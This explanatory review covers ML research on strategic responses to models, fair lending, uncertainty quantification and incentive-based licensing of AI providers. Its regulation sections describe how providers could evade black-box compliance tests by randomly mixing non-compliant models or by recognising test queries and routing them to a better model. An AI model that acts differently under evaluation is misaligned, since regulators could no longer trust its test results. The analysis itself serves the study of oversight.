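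Rodemann and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, to limit how far the data can move. If two distributions are piles of earth, the distance between them is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. If 3 per cent of people change their data, and no two data points are more than D apart, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.03D. A variant of order p averages the p-th powers of the distances travelled, then takes the p-th root. For p = 2, the same change can produce a distance of up to √0.03 × D, or about 0.17D.

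The worst case combines two problems. Here R(d, θ) is the risk of model θ on distribution d, d̂₀ is the original sample, d₀ is the original population, and b′ and b limit how far each can move:

- for the sample, minimise over θ the minimum of R(d, θ) over all d within b′ of d̂₀;
- for the population, minimise over θ the maximum of R(d, θ) over all d within b of d₀.

The first is a min-min problem, where the sample shifts in whatever way makes the model look best, and the second is a min-max problem, where the population shifts in whatever way makes it look worst. A guarantee for the released model has to account for the difference between the two.

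### A bound, term by term

The size of the shift depends on the response rate m/n, where n is the number of people in the sample and m is the largest number whose data change in any one round. The simplest of the bounds covers the case in which only the sample reacts. It limits the excess risk, which is how much worse the model does on the original population than the best model available. After T rounds of training, the excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no more than

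L(log(Cₐ/δ)/(C_b n))^(1/ν) + L Lₐ G (m/n)^(1/p) D + (2FL/√n)(12𝒞 + √(2 ln(1/δ))),

where G = (qᵀ⁻¹ − 1)/(q − 1) and q = ε(1 + Lₐ).

The first term accounts for the difference between a random sample and the population. L limits how fast the loss can change, Cₐ and C_b are constants, and ν is the number of dimensions in the data. Halving this term takes 2^ν times as much data, which is 16 times as much in four dimensions and about a million times in twenty.

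The second term accounts for people's reactions to the models. Lₐ measures how strongly the fitted model responds to a change in the data, and ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model or in the previous data. The term grows exponentially with the number of rounds if their combination q is above 1, and stays bounded if q is below 1. It is zero for the first model because nobody has reacted yet. The third term accounts for the usual error from choosing from a rich class of models with limited data. F is the largest output any model can give, and 𝒞 measures how varied the models are.

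As n grows, the first and third terms vanish. After the first round, the second term vanishes only if the share of people who react also shrinks to zero. For example, if 3 per cent of testers react regardless of how many there are, a larger test does not make the second term vanish.

When the population also reacts, the company must estimate what share of it will react. Rodemann and colleagues use m/n plus a margin for sampling error. Their estimate requires the testers to be a random sample, and drivers in San Francisco are not a random sample of Bay Area drivers.

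Each round of retraining on distorted data weakens the guarantee for the resulting model, so the first model has the tightest bound. But each round also provides another observation of how many people react, which can strengthen the guarantee. Suppose 300, 500 and 400 of 10,000 testers react in three rounds. A cautious estimate based on the worst round puts the population's rate below 5.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Pooling the rounds lowers that limit to 4.2 per cent. The paper therefore recommends releasing the first model and using the later rounds only to estimate the response. The pooled calculation treats the rounds as 30,000 independent observations, although the same 10,000 people take part each time. If the same people react in every round, the true uncertainty is larger.

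### German job seekers

They illustrated the bounds with records from Germany's Federal Employment Agency, a 2 per cent sample of the labour market from 1975 to 2017 with over 60 million rows in raw form. The model predicted who would remain unemployed. An agency that sends high-risk people to training changes the outcome it predicted, provided the training works. The model was a logistic regression on 28 features, and its accuracy was modest. Given one person who stayed unemployed and one who did not, it ranked them correctly 60 to 65 per cent of the time.

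In a cohort of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one changed feature after 14 days, a response rate of 3 per cent. From this they calculated that, with 95 per cent probability, the retrained model's risk in the population exceeds its training risk by at most about 0.3 nats, the unit of logistic loss. For comparison, a model that always predicts 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69. About 0.29 of the 0.3 came from the reactions and the rest from sampling. The sampling part is that small because the calculation uses an exponent of ½. With the exponent 1/ν from the bound above and the four dimensions they used, the sampling part would be about 0.20 and the total nearly 0.5.

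Historical records of predictions are rarely available, so the 1,816 changes might not be reactions to forecasts. Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise a "mere illustration".

They also simulated an agency that trains between 1 and 50 per cent of a second cohort, of 41,585 people, and assumed that everyone trained finds work. The bound rose with the share trained. They describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it, because the more people an agency helps, the less it can learn from its data about people it has not yet seen.

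The trade-off is plausible, but a rising upper bound does not prove that actual errors rise. With the chosen constants, the part of the bound due to reactions is 5.6 nats when the agency trains 1 per cent of people, but the largest loss those constants permit is about 5.3, so the simulated curve does not exclude any possible loss. The bounds are loose because they rest on almost no assumptions about how people react. An agency that assigned some training places at random could measure the effect of training, and might then predict better after training more people.

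### Which changes are real improvements?

Strategic learning assumes, more specifically, that people know something about how an institution assesses them and adapt to get a better result. Vo, Aadil and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection*, studied colleges that publish how they weigh school grades and scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. In their simulations, based on an earlier estimate from real data, one extra point of school grade average raises the later college average by about half a point, while a higher SAT score has no effect on it. Studying for the SAT therefore improves an applicant's chances of admission without improving their college grades.

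Earlier work chose weights that would improve the whole pool of applicants. With limited places, a college cares about the students it enrols. Their average result has two parts, what they would have achieved anyway and what they gained by responding to the rule. Under simplifying assumptions, the college's best weights are proportional to

α + γEEᵀθ*,

where α is the direction that selects the strongest applicants, θ* contains the true effects of grades and SAT scores, E describes how effort turns into better marks, and γ is how much applicants want a place.

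Suppose that, for SAT scores and grades respectively, α is (0.5, 0) and EEᵀθ* is (0, 0.5). The SAT has the higher α because it reveals advantages students already have. With γ = 1, the college weights SAT scores and grades equally, although effort spent on the SAT is wasted. The resulting improvement is 0.35, compared with 0.5 if only grades counted. Vo and colleagues propose that a regulator should at least forbid rules that make the selected students worse off than if they had not responded. The regulator would need to know θ* to check this.

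Hidden confounders such as family background make θ* hard to estimate, and the college sees results only for students it admitted, which invalidates the usual instrumental-variable method. The proposed solution is for the college to publish the same rule twice, the second time with all weights multiplied by a constant. If everyone responds with the same effort, the ranking of applicants stays the same and the college admits the same kind of student, but how much those students have prepared differs. If the average school grade of those admitted rises by 0.2 and their average college grade by 0.1, the effect is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Using several such pairs with different weights separates the effects of school grades and SAT scores.

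When several colleges compete, each one's rule affects the others' applicants, so they must all rescale their weights in the same rounds. In simulations this removed the bias, and when a third college joined two cooperating ones, the estimates of all three improved. Optimal selection brought only a small gain, with 2.530 for the best weights against 2.511 for the causal ones. Nobody tried the method on real applicants, and it relies on all applicants turning effort into marks equally well, which is unlikely if some can pay for tutors.

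### Explanations that do not mislead

Institutions seldom publish their whole model, and a partial explanation can lead people to make choices that leave them worse off. A car insurer might explain its pricing with a simpler model, which predicts that installing a tracking device will cut the premium by 200 euros. If the true saving is 80 euros and the device costs 120, a customer who installs it expects to gain 80 euros but loses 40.

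Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, call a response non-harmful if the person ends up at least as well off as by doing nothing, after the cost of the change. They proved that a simplified model f can guarantee this for every possible cost only if it never overstates a saving. If g is the true model and x₀ the customer's current situation, then

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

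must hold for every change x that lowers the true premium.

The insurer could instead recommend one action and state the exact premium that would follow. The customer can then compare the true saving with the cost of the action, and can decline. If another kind of explanation would lead the customer to a non-harmful action, the insurer can get the same response by recommending that action. For this to hold for a general policy, customers with the same recorded features must respond in the same way to the same explanation.

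In a simulation with 100 customers, explanations based on Taylor expansions, which approximate the model near the customer's position, led 49 per cent to reduce their welfare. LIME, a popular explanation tool, misled 95 per cent. Recommendations misled nobody, even when the researchers chose them at random, but this follows from the assumption that customers accept only what benefits them. On German credit data with simulated responses, training the recommendations together with the model gave an F₁ score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for fixed recommendation rules, but the share of people who followed the advice fell from 100 to 84 per cent.

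The guarantee still lets the insurer choose the recommendation to suit its own goals, so it can suggest a change that saves the customer 5 euros when another would save 100. Customers also learn little from a recommendation about why their first premium was high, which they would need to know to contest it.

### Lending to people the model would reject

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, assume that the decision does not change whether a person would repay, unlike the interest rate in the earlier example. It only determines whether anyone finds out. They argue that the lender should learn a decision policy directly instead of predicting repayment and applying a cut-off. The policy π(x, z) is the probability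 of a loan for someone with features x in group z, and the objective is to maximise

E[π(x, z)(P(repayment | x, z) − c)] − (λ/2)(b₀ − b₁)².

The first part is the lender's profit, where c is the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even. In the second part, b₀ and b₁ are the shares of people in each group who receive loans, and λ sets how much profit the lender gives up to bring those shares closer together.

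They illustrated the problem with American credit scores and a break-even repayment rate of 70 per cent. A hypothetical new bank first lent only to applicants above some score, then trained a model on the repayments it saw. For each starting cut-off between 500 and 800, they drew 10,000 scores, 80 per cent from white applicants and 20 per cent from black applicants. If the bank started at 650 or higher, the decisions it learned were essentially useless however much data it collected. At high cut-offs the two groups received loans at equal rates, but the bank earned almost nothing. Lower starting cut-offs led to nearly optimal profits.

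Lowering the cut-off does not always solve the problem, because the bank still learns nothing about anyone below it. Many learning algorithms change a model only when it makes mistakes on the training data. If the bank correctly predicts the outcome of every loan it grants, such an algorithm leaves the cut-off unchanged, and creditworthy people below it stay excluded.

Kilbertus and colleagues proved that the bank can learn the best policy if everyone has some chance of a loan. Suppose it lends to one in twenty applicants below the old cut-off. It then counts each repayment or default among them twenty times, to account for the nineteen applicants it turned down. If 75 per cent repay, it should lend to the whole group. The selection need not be strictly random, and accepting every twentieth applicant would also work. But if the chance of a loan is very small, the estimates become unreliable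 because a few loans count for so much. In experiments on synthetic and real-world data, when predictions were imperfect, learning to decide in this way did better than learning to predict.

Exploration can harm borrowers as well as the bank. If only 40 per cent of the new borrowers repay, the bank loses an average of 0.3 units per loan, and those who default may lose their savings and their credit standing. The objective includes the bank's loss but not theirs. The researchers reject full randomisation, which in a criminal court would mean releasing defendants by coin toss, and say that criminal justice needs a wider ethical debate. For lending, they favour always granting loans where the evidence is good and randomising only elsewhere. Refusing to explore also harms people, namely creditworthy applicants whom the bank never identifies. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous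 Selective Labels Problem*, found that the best policy depends on how much the lender values the future. A lender that maximises its long-run average return always keeps some chance of acceptance, while one that discounts future profits may at some point stop lending.

Equal loan rates are one definition of fairness. Another is counterfactual invariance, which requires that a predictor's output for a person would be the same if, for example, their sex were different. Quinzan, Muandet and colleagues proposed a version of this condition that compares distributions of predictions. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only inputs that the protected characteristic does not affect. In such a model, if sex influences every item on a loan application, the predictor must give every applicant the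 same score.

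## Reliability at the limits of a model's knowledge, and the regulation of AI providers

In April 2026, Muandet gave a talk at LMU Munich titled *Machine Learning at the Edge of Ignorance*. In the abstract, he argues that distribution shift, adversarial manipulation, lack of robustness, catastrophic forgetting (losing old skills while learning new ones), hallucinations, safety risks and misalignment all reflect the challenge of operating reliably at "the boundary between what a model knows and what it does not" (Muandet, 2026). He wants systems that can represent the limits of their knowledge, reason about them and communicate them.

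CISPA (2024) introduced a podcast interview with Muandet by describing his focus as making AI truly intelligent, "not just behaving like it is". The workshops he has since helped to organise are more specific. The first, EIML (2025), defined "epistemic intelligence" as a system's capacity to recognise and communicate what it does not know.

The diagnosis fits some of the failures better than others. A skin cancer detector given images from an unfamiliar camera, or a language model that invents a reference, gives a confident answer where it lacks information. With a reliable measure of its own uncertainty, it could pass the case to a person. Misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that people do not want, can occur even when the system has all the relevant information. Suppose a video service trains its recommender to maximise viewing time. The recommender may predict exactly how long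 each person will watch and how much they will regret it. Better uncertainty estimates would not change its choices, because its objective does not include regret.

One response is to treat the objective as unknown. Muandet (2026), in *Call for Papers*, invited work for a second workshop on alignment under "incomplete, evolving, or strategically manipulated objectives" and on modelling uncertainty about values instead of optimising a fixed reward. Suppose the recommender gives a 70 per cent chance that people value the extra viewing, which is then worth 1, and a 30 per cent chance that they will regret it, which makes it worth −3. The expected value is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the recommender should hold back or ask. But this helps only if the system already aims at whatever people turn out to value, and giving it that aim is a large part of the alignment problem. EIML's page for the second workshop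 goes further than the talk by adding strategic behaviour to incomplete information as a cause of alignment failures, which it describes as mismatches between a system's beliefs, its incentives and social objectives. These are topics for submissions, and Muandet has not yet published a method for the case where the incentives are wrong.

### Comparing sets of distributions

In his 2026–27 course, *Imprecise Probabilistic Machine Learning*, Muandet teaches alternatives to classical probability, which he considers too narrow for uncertainties of this kind. The classical probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, but with a credal set, one can give each event its lowest probability in the set. For the clinic with a cancer rate between 10 and 30 per cent, that is 10 per cent for cancer and 70 per cent for no cancer. These add up to 80 per cent, and the missing 20 points measure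 the ignorance about the rate.

*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Chau, Schrab and colleagues, including Muandet, 2024) presents statistical tests for such sets. In the paper's example, researchers compare insulin levels in Germany and China using data from several hospitals in each country. An ordinary two-sample test compares two distributions, so the researchers must first choose a weight for each hospital without knowing how well it represents its country. The credal test instead compares all weighted mixtures of the German hospitals with all weighted mixtures of the Chinese ones.

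Suppose 10 and 30 per cent of patients have high insulin at two German hospitals, against 20 and 40 per cent at two Chinese ones. Equal weights give national rates of 20 and 30 per cent, and with enough patients an ordinary test will find a difference. The credal sets run from 10 to 30 and from 20 to 40 per cent, and the researchers can test four hypotheses about them:

- Specification: a single distribution belongs to a set. The Chinese hospital with 20 per cent belongs to the German set.
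- Inclusion: one set contains the other. Here neither does.
- Equality: the sets are identical, which is also false here.
- Plausibility: the sets overlap. They do, from 20 to 30 per cent.

Rejecting plausibility would mean that no weighting of the hospitals can explain the difference between the countries, but failing to reject it would not prove that the countries agree.

To test for overlap, the researchers use part of the data to find the weights that minimize the MMD between the two mixtures. They then draw samples from these mixtures using the held-out data and run an ordinary kernel test, which compares the observed MMD with the values obtained by repeatedly shuffling the two samples together. The specification test needs weights on one side only. The inclusion test repeats the specification test for every hospital, with a stricter threshold because there are several chances of a false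 alarm. The equality test checks inclusion in both directions.

The estimated weights are never exactly right, so the mixtures differ slightly even when the sets overlap. A larger sample reduces this error, but if the share of data used for the final test stays fixed, the test becomes more sensitive to the error at the same pace, and the excess false alarms persist. Chau and colleagues therefore shrink that share as the sample grows. Their recommended rule uses about 25 per cent of the data for the final test when each source has 100 observations, and about 16 per cent when it has 1,000. They proved that the false alarm rate then approaches the chosen level and that the tests detect any fixed difference given enough data. In simulations at the 5 per cent level, an even split caused too many false alarms in every test except inclusion. With the shrinking share, the rate reached 5 per cent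 as samples grew, and the tests detected real differences more often than existing methods.

A developer who has trained a model for every mixture of hospitals A and B could apply the specification test to the first data from a new clinic. A rejection means the clinic lies outside the range the developer prepared for. However, if the developer has images but no diagnoses, the test will miss a change in how the images relate to disease.

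Chau and colleagues also point out that adding a source can only enlarge a credal set or leave it unchanged, so more evidence can, oddly, increase measured ignorance. A third German hospital with a rate of 60 per cent would stretch the German set to 10–60 per cent, which would then contain the whole Chinese set. They advise researchers to use judgement about such outliers, perhaps with the help of Muandet's earlier method for detecting anomalous groups. Relying on judgement brings back some of the subjective choice they set out to avoid.

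### Explanations with error bars

A model can also be uncertain about the reasons for its prediction. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a prediction among the input features. The value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ c(S)[ν(S ∪ i) − ν(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of other features, ν(S) is the average prediction for someone about whom one knows only the features in S, and c(S) is a weight that depends on the size of S. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, extended this to Gaussian processes. Since a Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, each ν(S) is a random quantity, and so is each φᵢ. They proved that the φᵢ follow a joint normal distribution and derived its mean and covariance. The values keep the usual properties of Shapley values, such as adding up to the prediction.

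Earlier methods divided the variance of the prediction among the features, but this does not give the variance of the explanation. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is the sum of a contribution from her age and one from her blood pressure. The training data contain many patients who resemble her in both respects but few who resemble her in only one, so the model estimates the sum much more precisely than either contribution. If each contribution has variance 1 and their covariance is −0.9, the prediction has variance 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. Dividing that variance between the two features gives 0.1 each, but each attribution has variance 1. A doctor could rely on the risk estimate without being able to tell how much of it is due to age.

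The error bars cover uncertainty about the function, assuming a Gaussian process is a suitable model, but not uncertainty about whether the features cause the outcome. Computation is also difficult because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million for 20 features. Sampling only some of the sets adds error, which a variant of the method includes in the error bars. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025), which Muandet's group presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, avoids sampling for Gaussian processes that model each feature's own effect and every interaction separately, a structure that neural networks lack. It uses recursive formulas to compute the exact mean and variance in time proportional to the square of the number of features.

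### Licences for AI providers

These tools depend on their users wanting to know the answer. A company that sells a model may profit from hiding the model's weaknesses, and it knows more about the model than a regulator does. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), which Muandet co-wrote, asks when a regulator can arrange incentives so that every compliant provider enters the market and every non-compliant one chooses to stay out. The paper calls this the perfect market outcome.

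The regulator cannot look inside the model. It sees only evidence Z, such as whether the model is right on a randomly drawn test case, and the requirement divides the possible distributions of Z into compliant and non-compliant ones. A provider pays an entry fee C and picks a licence from a menu. The licence sets what the provider may earn for each possible value of the evidence, from 0 up to a market cap R, which is larger than C. Providers know their own distribution and enter if they expect to earn more than C. The menu must meet two conditions:

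- Obedience: no non-compliant provider can expect more than C from any licence.
- Feasibility: every compliant provider can expect more than C from at least one licence.

A pass-or-fail test is a simple licence, worth R to anyone who passes. If bad models pass with probability α, their providers expect αR, so α must not exceed C/R, where C is the fee, if the test is to keep them away. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the limit is 6 per cent. A conventional 5 per cent test keeps bad providers away, since they expect 12.5. With a fee of 10, the same test would attract them, and one in twenty would pass. Making the test much stricter would not solve this, because compliant providers also stay away once their own chance of passing falls below C/R.

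The main theorem states that a menu with both properties exists exactly when the non-compliant distributions form a credal set. The condition is necessary because if no licence has an expected payoff above C under either of two distributions, none does under a mixture of them. The distributions that a menu excludes therefore form a convex set, and a similar argument shows that the set is closed. The condition is also sufficient. If the non-compliant distributions form a credal set, then for any compliant distribution, some function of the evidence has a higher average under that distribution than under any member of the set. The regulator can rescale this function so that it stays between 0 and R and its highest average within the set is exactly C. Only providers outside the set can profit from the resulting licence.

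### Mixtures and checklists

Suppose a rule requires more than 70 per cent accuracy for each of two groups. Model g is right for 90 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B, and model h has the reverse accuracies, so both fail. A provider who sends each query to g or h with equal probability reaches 75 per cent for both groups and passes without improving either model. No menu of licences based on single test cases can prevent this while admitting honest models with the same accuracy. If a licence gives the mixture expected earnings of 16 against a fee of 15, the expected earnings of g and h average 16, so at least one of them earns 16 or more and would also profit.

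This rule is a checklist with two items. The regulator could enforce either item alone, but a provider who fails either one is non-compliant, and the union of two convex sets is rarely convex. The regulator can enforce a minimum score at every threshold if the score meets a continuity condition and a mixture of two models never scores higher than the better of the two. Average accuracy meets the mixture condition, but worst-group accuracy does not. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing worst-group accuracy with a weighted average, but in this example g and h would then both pass with 75 per cent. The regulator can instead ban all mixtures of non-compliant models, which excludes the non-compliant providers but also some compliant ones.

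The mixture may not evade the rule at all, because a member of group B has a 75 per cent chance of a correct answer whether the provider uses one model or switches between two.

The theorem is also less restrictive when a licence can depend on several independent cases. Suppose a rule bans models that give a positive answer at a rate p of at most 30 per cent or at least 70 per cent. With one case, no licence can favour a rate of 50 per cent over both 30 and 70. With two independent cases, the regulator can pay the provider R when the answers differ. The expected payment is 2p(1 − p)R, which is 0.42R at 30 and 70 per cent and higher in between. A fee of 0.42R therefore produces the perfect market outcome, although the banned rates do not form a convex set. With enough independent cases, a regulator could enforce the accuracy checklist in a similar way, except for providers who only just comply.

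### Betting on compliance

Singh and colleagues build their menus from statistical tests that start from the assumption that the provider is non-compliant. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof, and it discharges that burden by betting. The entry fee is the first stake. Before each case the provider chooses a bet λᵢ ≥ 0 that its score h(zᵢ) will exceed the limit τ, and after n cases the licence is worth

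min{C ∏(1 + λᵢ(h(zᵢ) − τ)), R},

where ∏ means that the factors for all n cases are multiplied together.

With a minimum accuracy of 80 per cent and a constant bet of 0.5, each correct answer multiplies the stake by 1.1 and each error multiplies it by 0.6. On average, a provider with 80 per cent accuracy breaks even, and one with 75 per cent accuracy loses 2.5 per cent of its stake per case. If a model gets 90 of 100 cases right, a fee of 15 grows to about 480, which the cap reduces to 250. If it gets 75 right, the fee shrinks to about 0.05. The regulator never has to list the prohibited distributions, but it must express its requirement as a limit on an average.

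In their first experiment, three prohibited distributions give three possible outcomes the probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 in different orders. A provider that picks among them at random produces each outcome a third of the time. A regulator that tests only against the three listed distributions licenses this provider, but one that tests against all their mixtures does not, and the provider stays out. The first regulator's test still works against each listed distribution, so the regulator has made a mistake only if it meant to ban mixtures as well.

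The second experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear on water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The non-compliant provider used ordinary ERM, and the compliant one used Group-DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group. The regulator first used 300 images for calibration. With C = 15 and R = 250, the compliant provider's licence then grew to the cap, while the other provider never recovered its fee. The difference came from hard images, such as waterbirds on land. The experiment shows that the licence can separate two known kinds of model. However, the regulator had defined the prohibited set as mixtures of an ERM model and random guessing, so a model that relied on the background in some other way might fall outside it.

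The third experiment requires the rates of positive predictions in two groups to differ by less than 0.6. Gaps in either direction count, so this rule also fails the theorem's condition. For example, an equal mix of two non-compliant providers, one with rates of 0.1 and 0.8 and the other with 0.8 and 0.1, has a rate of 0.45 in both groups and therefore no gap. As a substitute for the gap, the regulator draws one person from each group and scores |Y₀ − Y₁|, which is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. The average score is never below the true gap, so non-compliant providers cannot expect a profit, but it can be high enough to keep compliant providers out. A provider with positive rates of 0.10 and 0.65 has an allowed gap of 0.55, but its predictions differ with probability 0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.62, so it would lose money on average and stays out. In the simulations,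 a provider with a gap of 0.5 also stayed out, and participation began at a gap of 0.45.

This loss of compliant providers, which Singh and colleagues consider minor, is small only because the limit of 0.6 is loose. If both groups have the same positive rate p, the true gap is zero, but the predictions still differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A limit of 0.1 would therefore exclude every such model with a positive rate between about 5 and 95 per cent.

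### Assumptions about providers and test data

The scheme makes non-compliance unprofitable on average, which deters providers who know their own model and care about expected profit, but it does not stop anyone from entering. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real providers may avoid risk, reason badly or coordinate with each other. A small compliant firm may be unwilling to stake its fee, while a reckless one enters anyway. For the deterrent to work, the licence must also be the provider's only gain. If a place in the market is worth 1,000 because of the customer data it brings, a 6 per cent chance of passing is worth 60, four times the fee of 15, so entry is still profitable. Singh and colleagues also warn that shifting the burden of proof may raise the cost of entry and favour large incumbents.

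Much of the difficulty arises because trade secrets often leave regulators with only black-box access. An inspector who could see the system could distinguish random switching between g and h from a single model that is 75 per cent accurate for both groups. Black-box tests also depend on the provider giving the regulator the same model it gives customers. A provider that recognises the test queries could send them to a better model.

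Finally, the test data have to represent the cases that matter. In the Waterbirds test set, half the images show a bird on the wrong background, compared with 5 per cent of the training images. Test data like the training set would have given the regulator a tenth as many of the cases that separate the two providers. Even a representative test set can go out of date after the licence is granted, because people may change their behaviour in response to the model.
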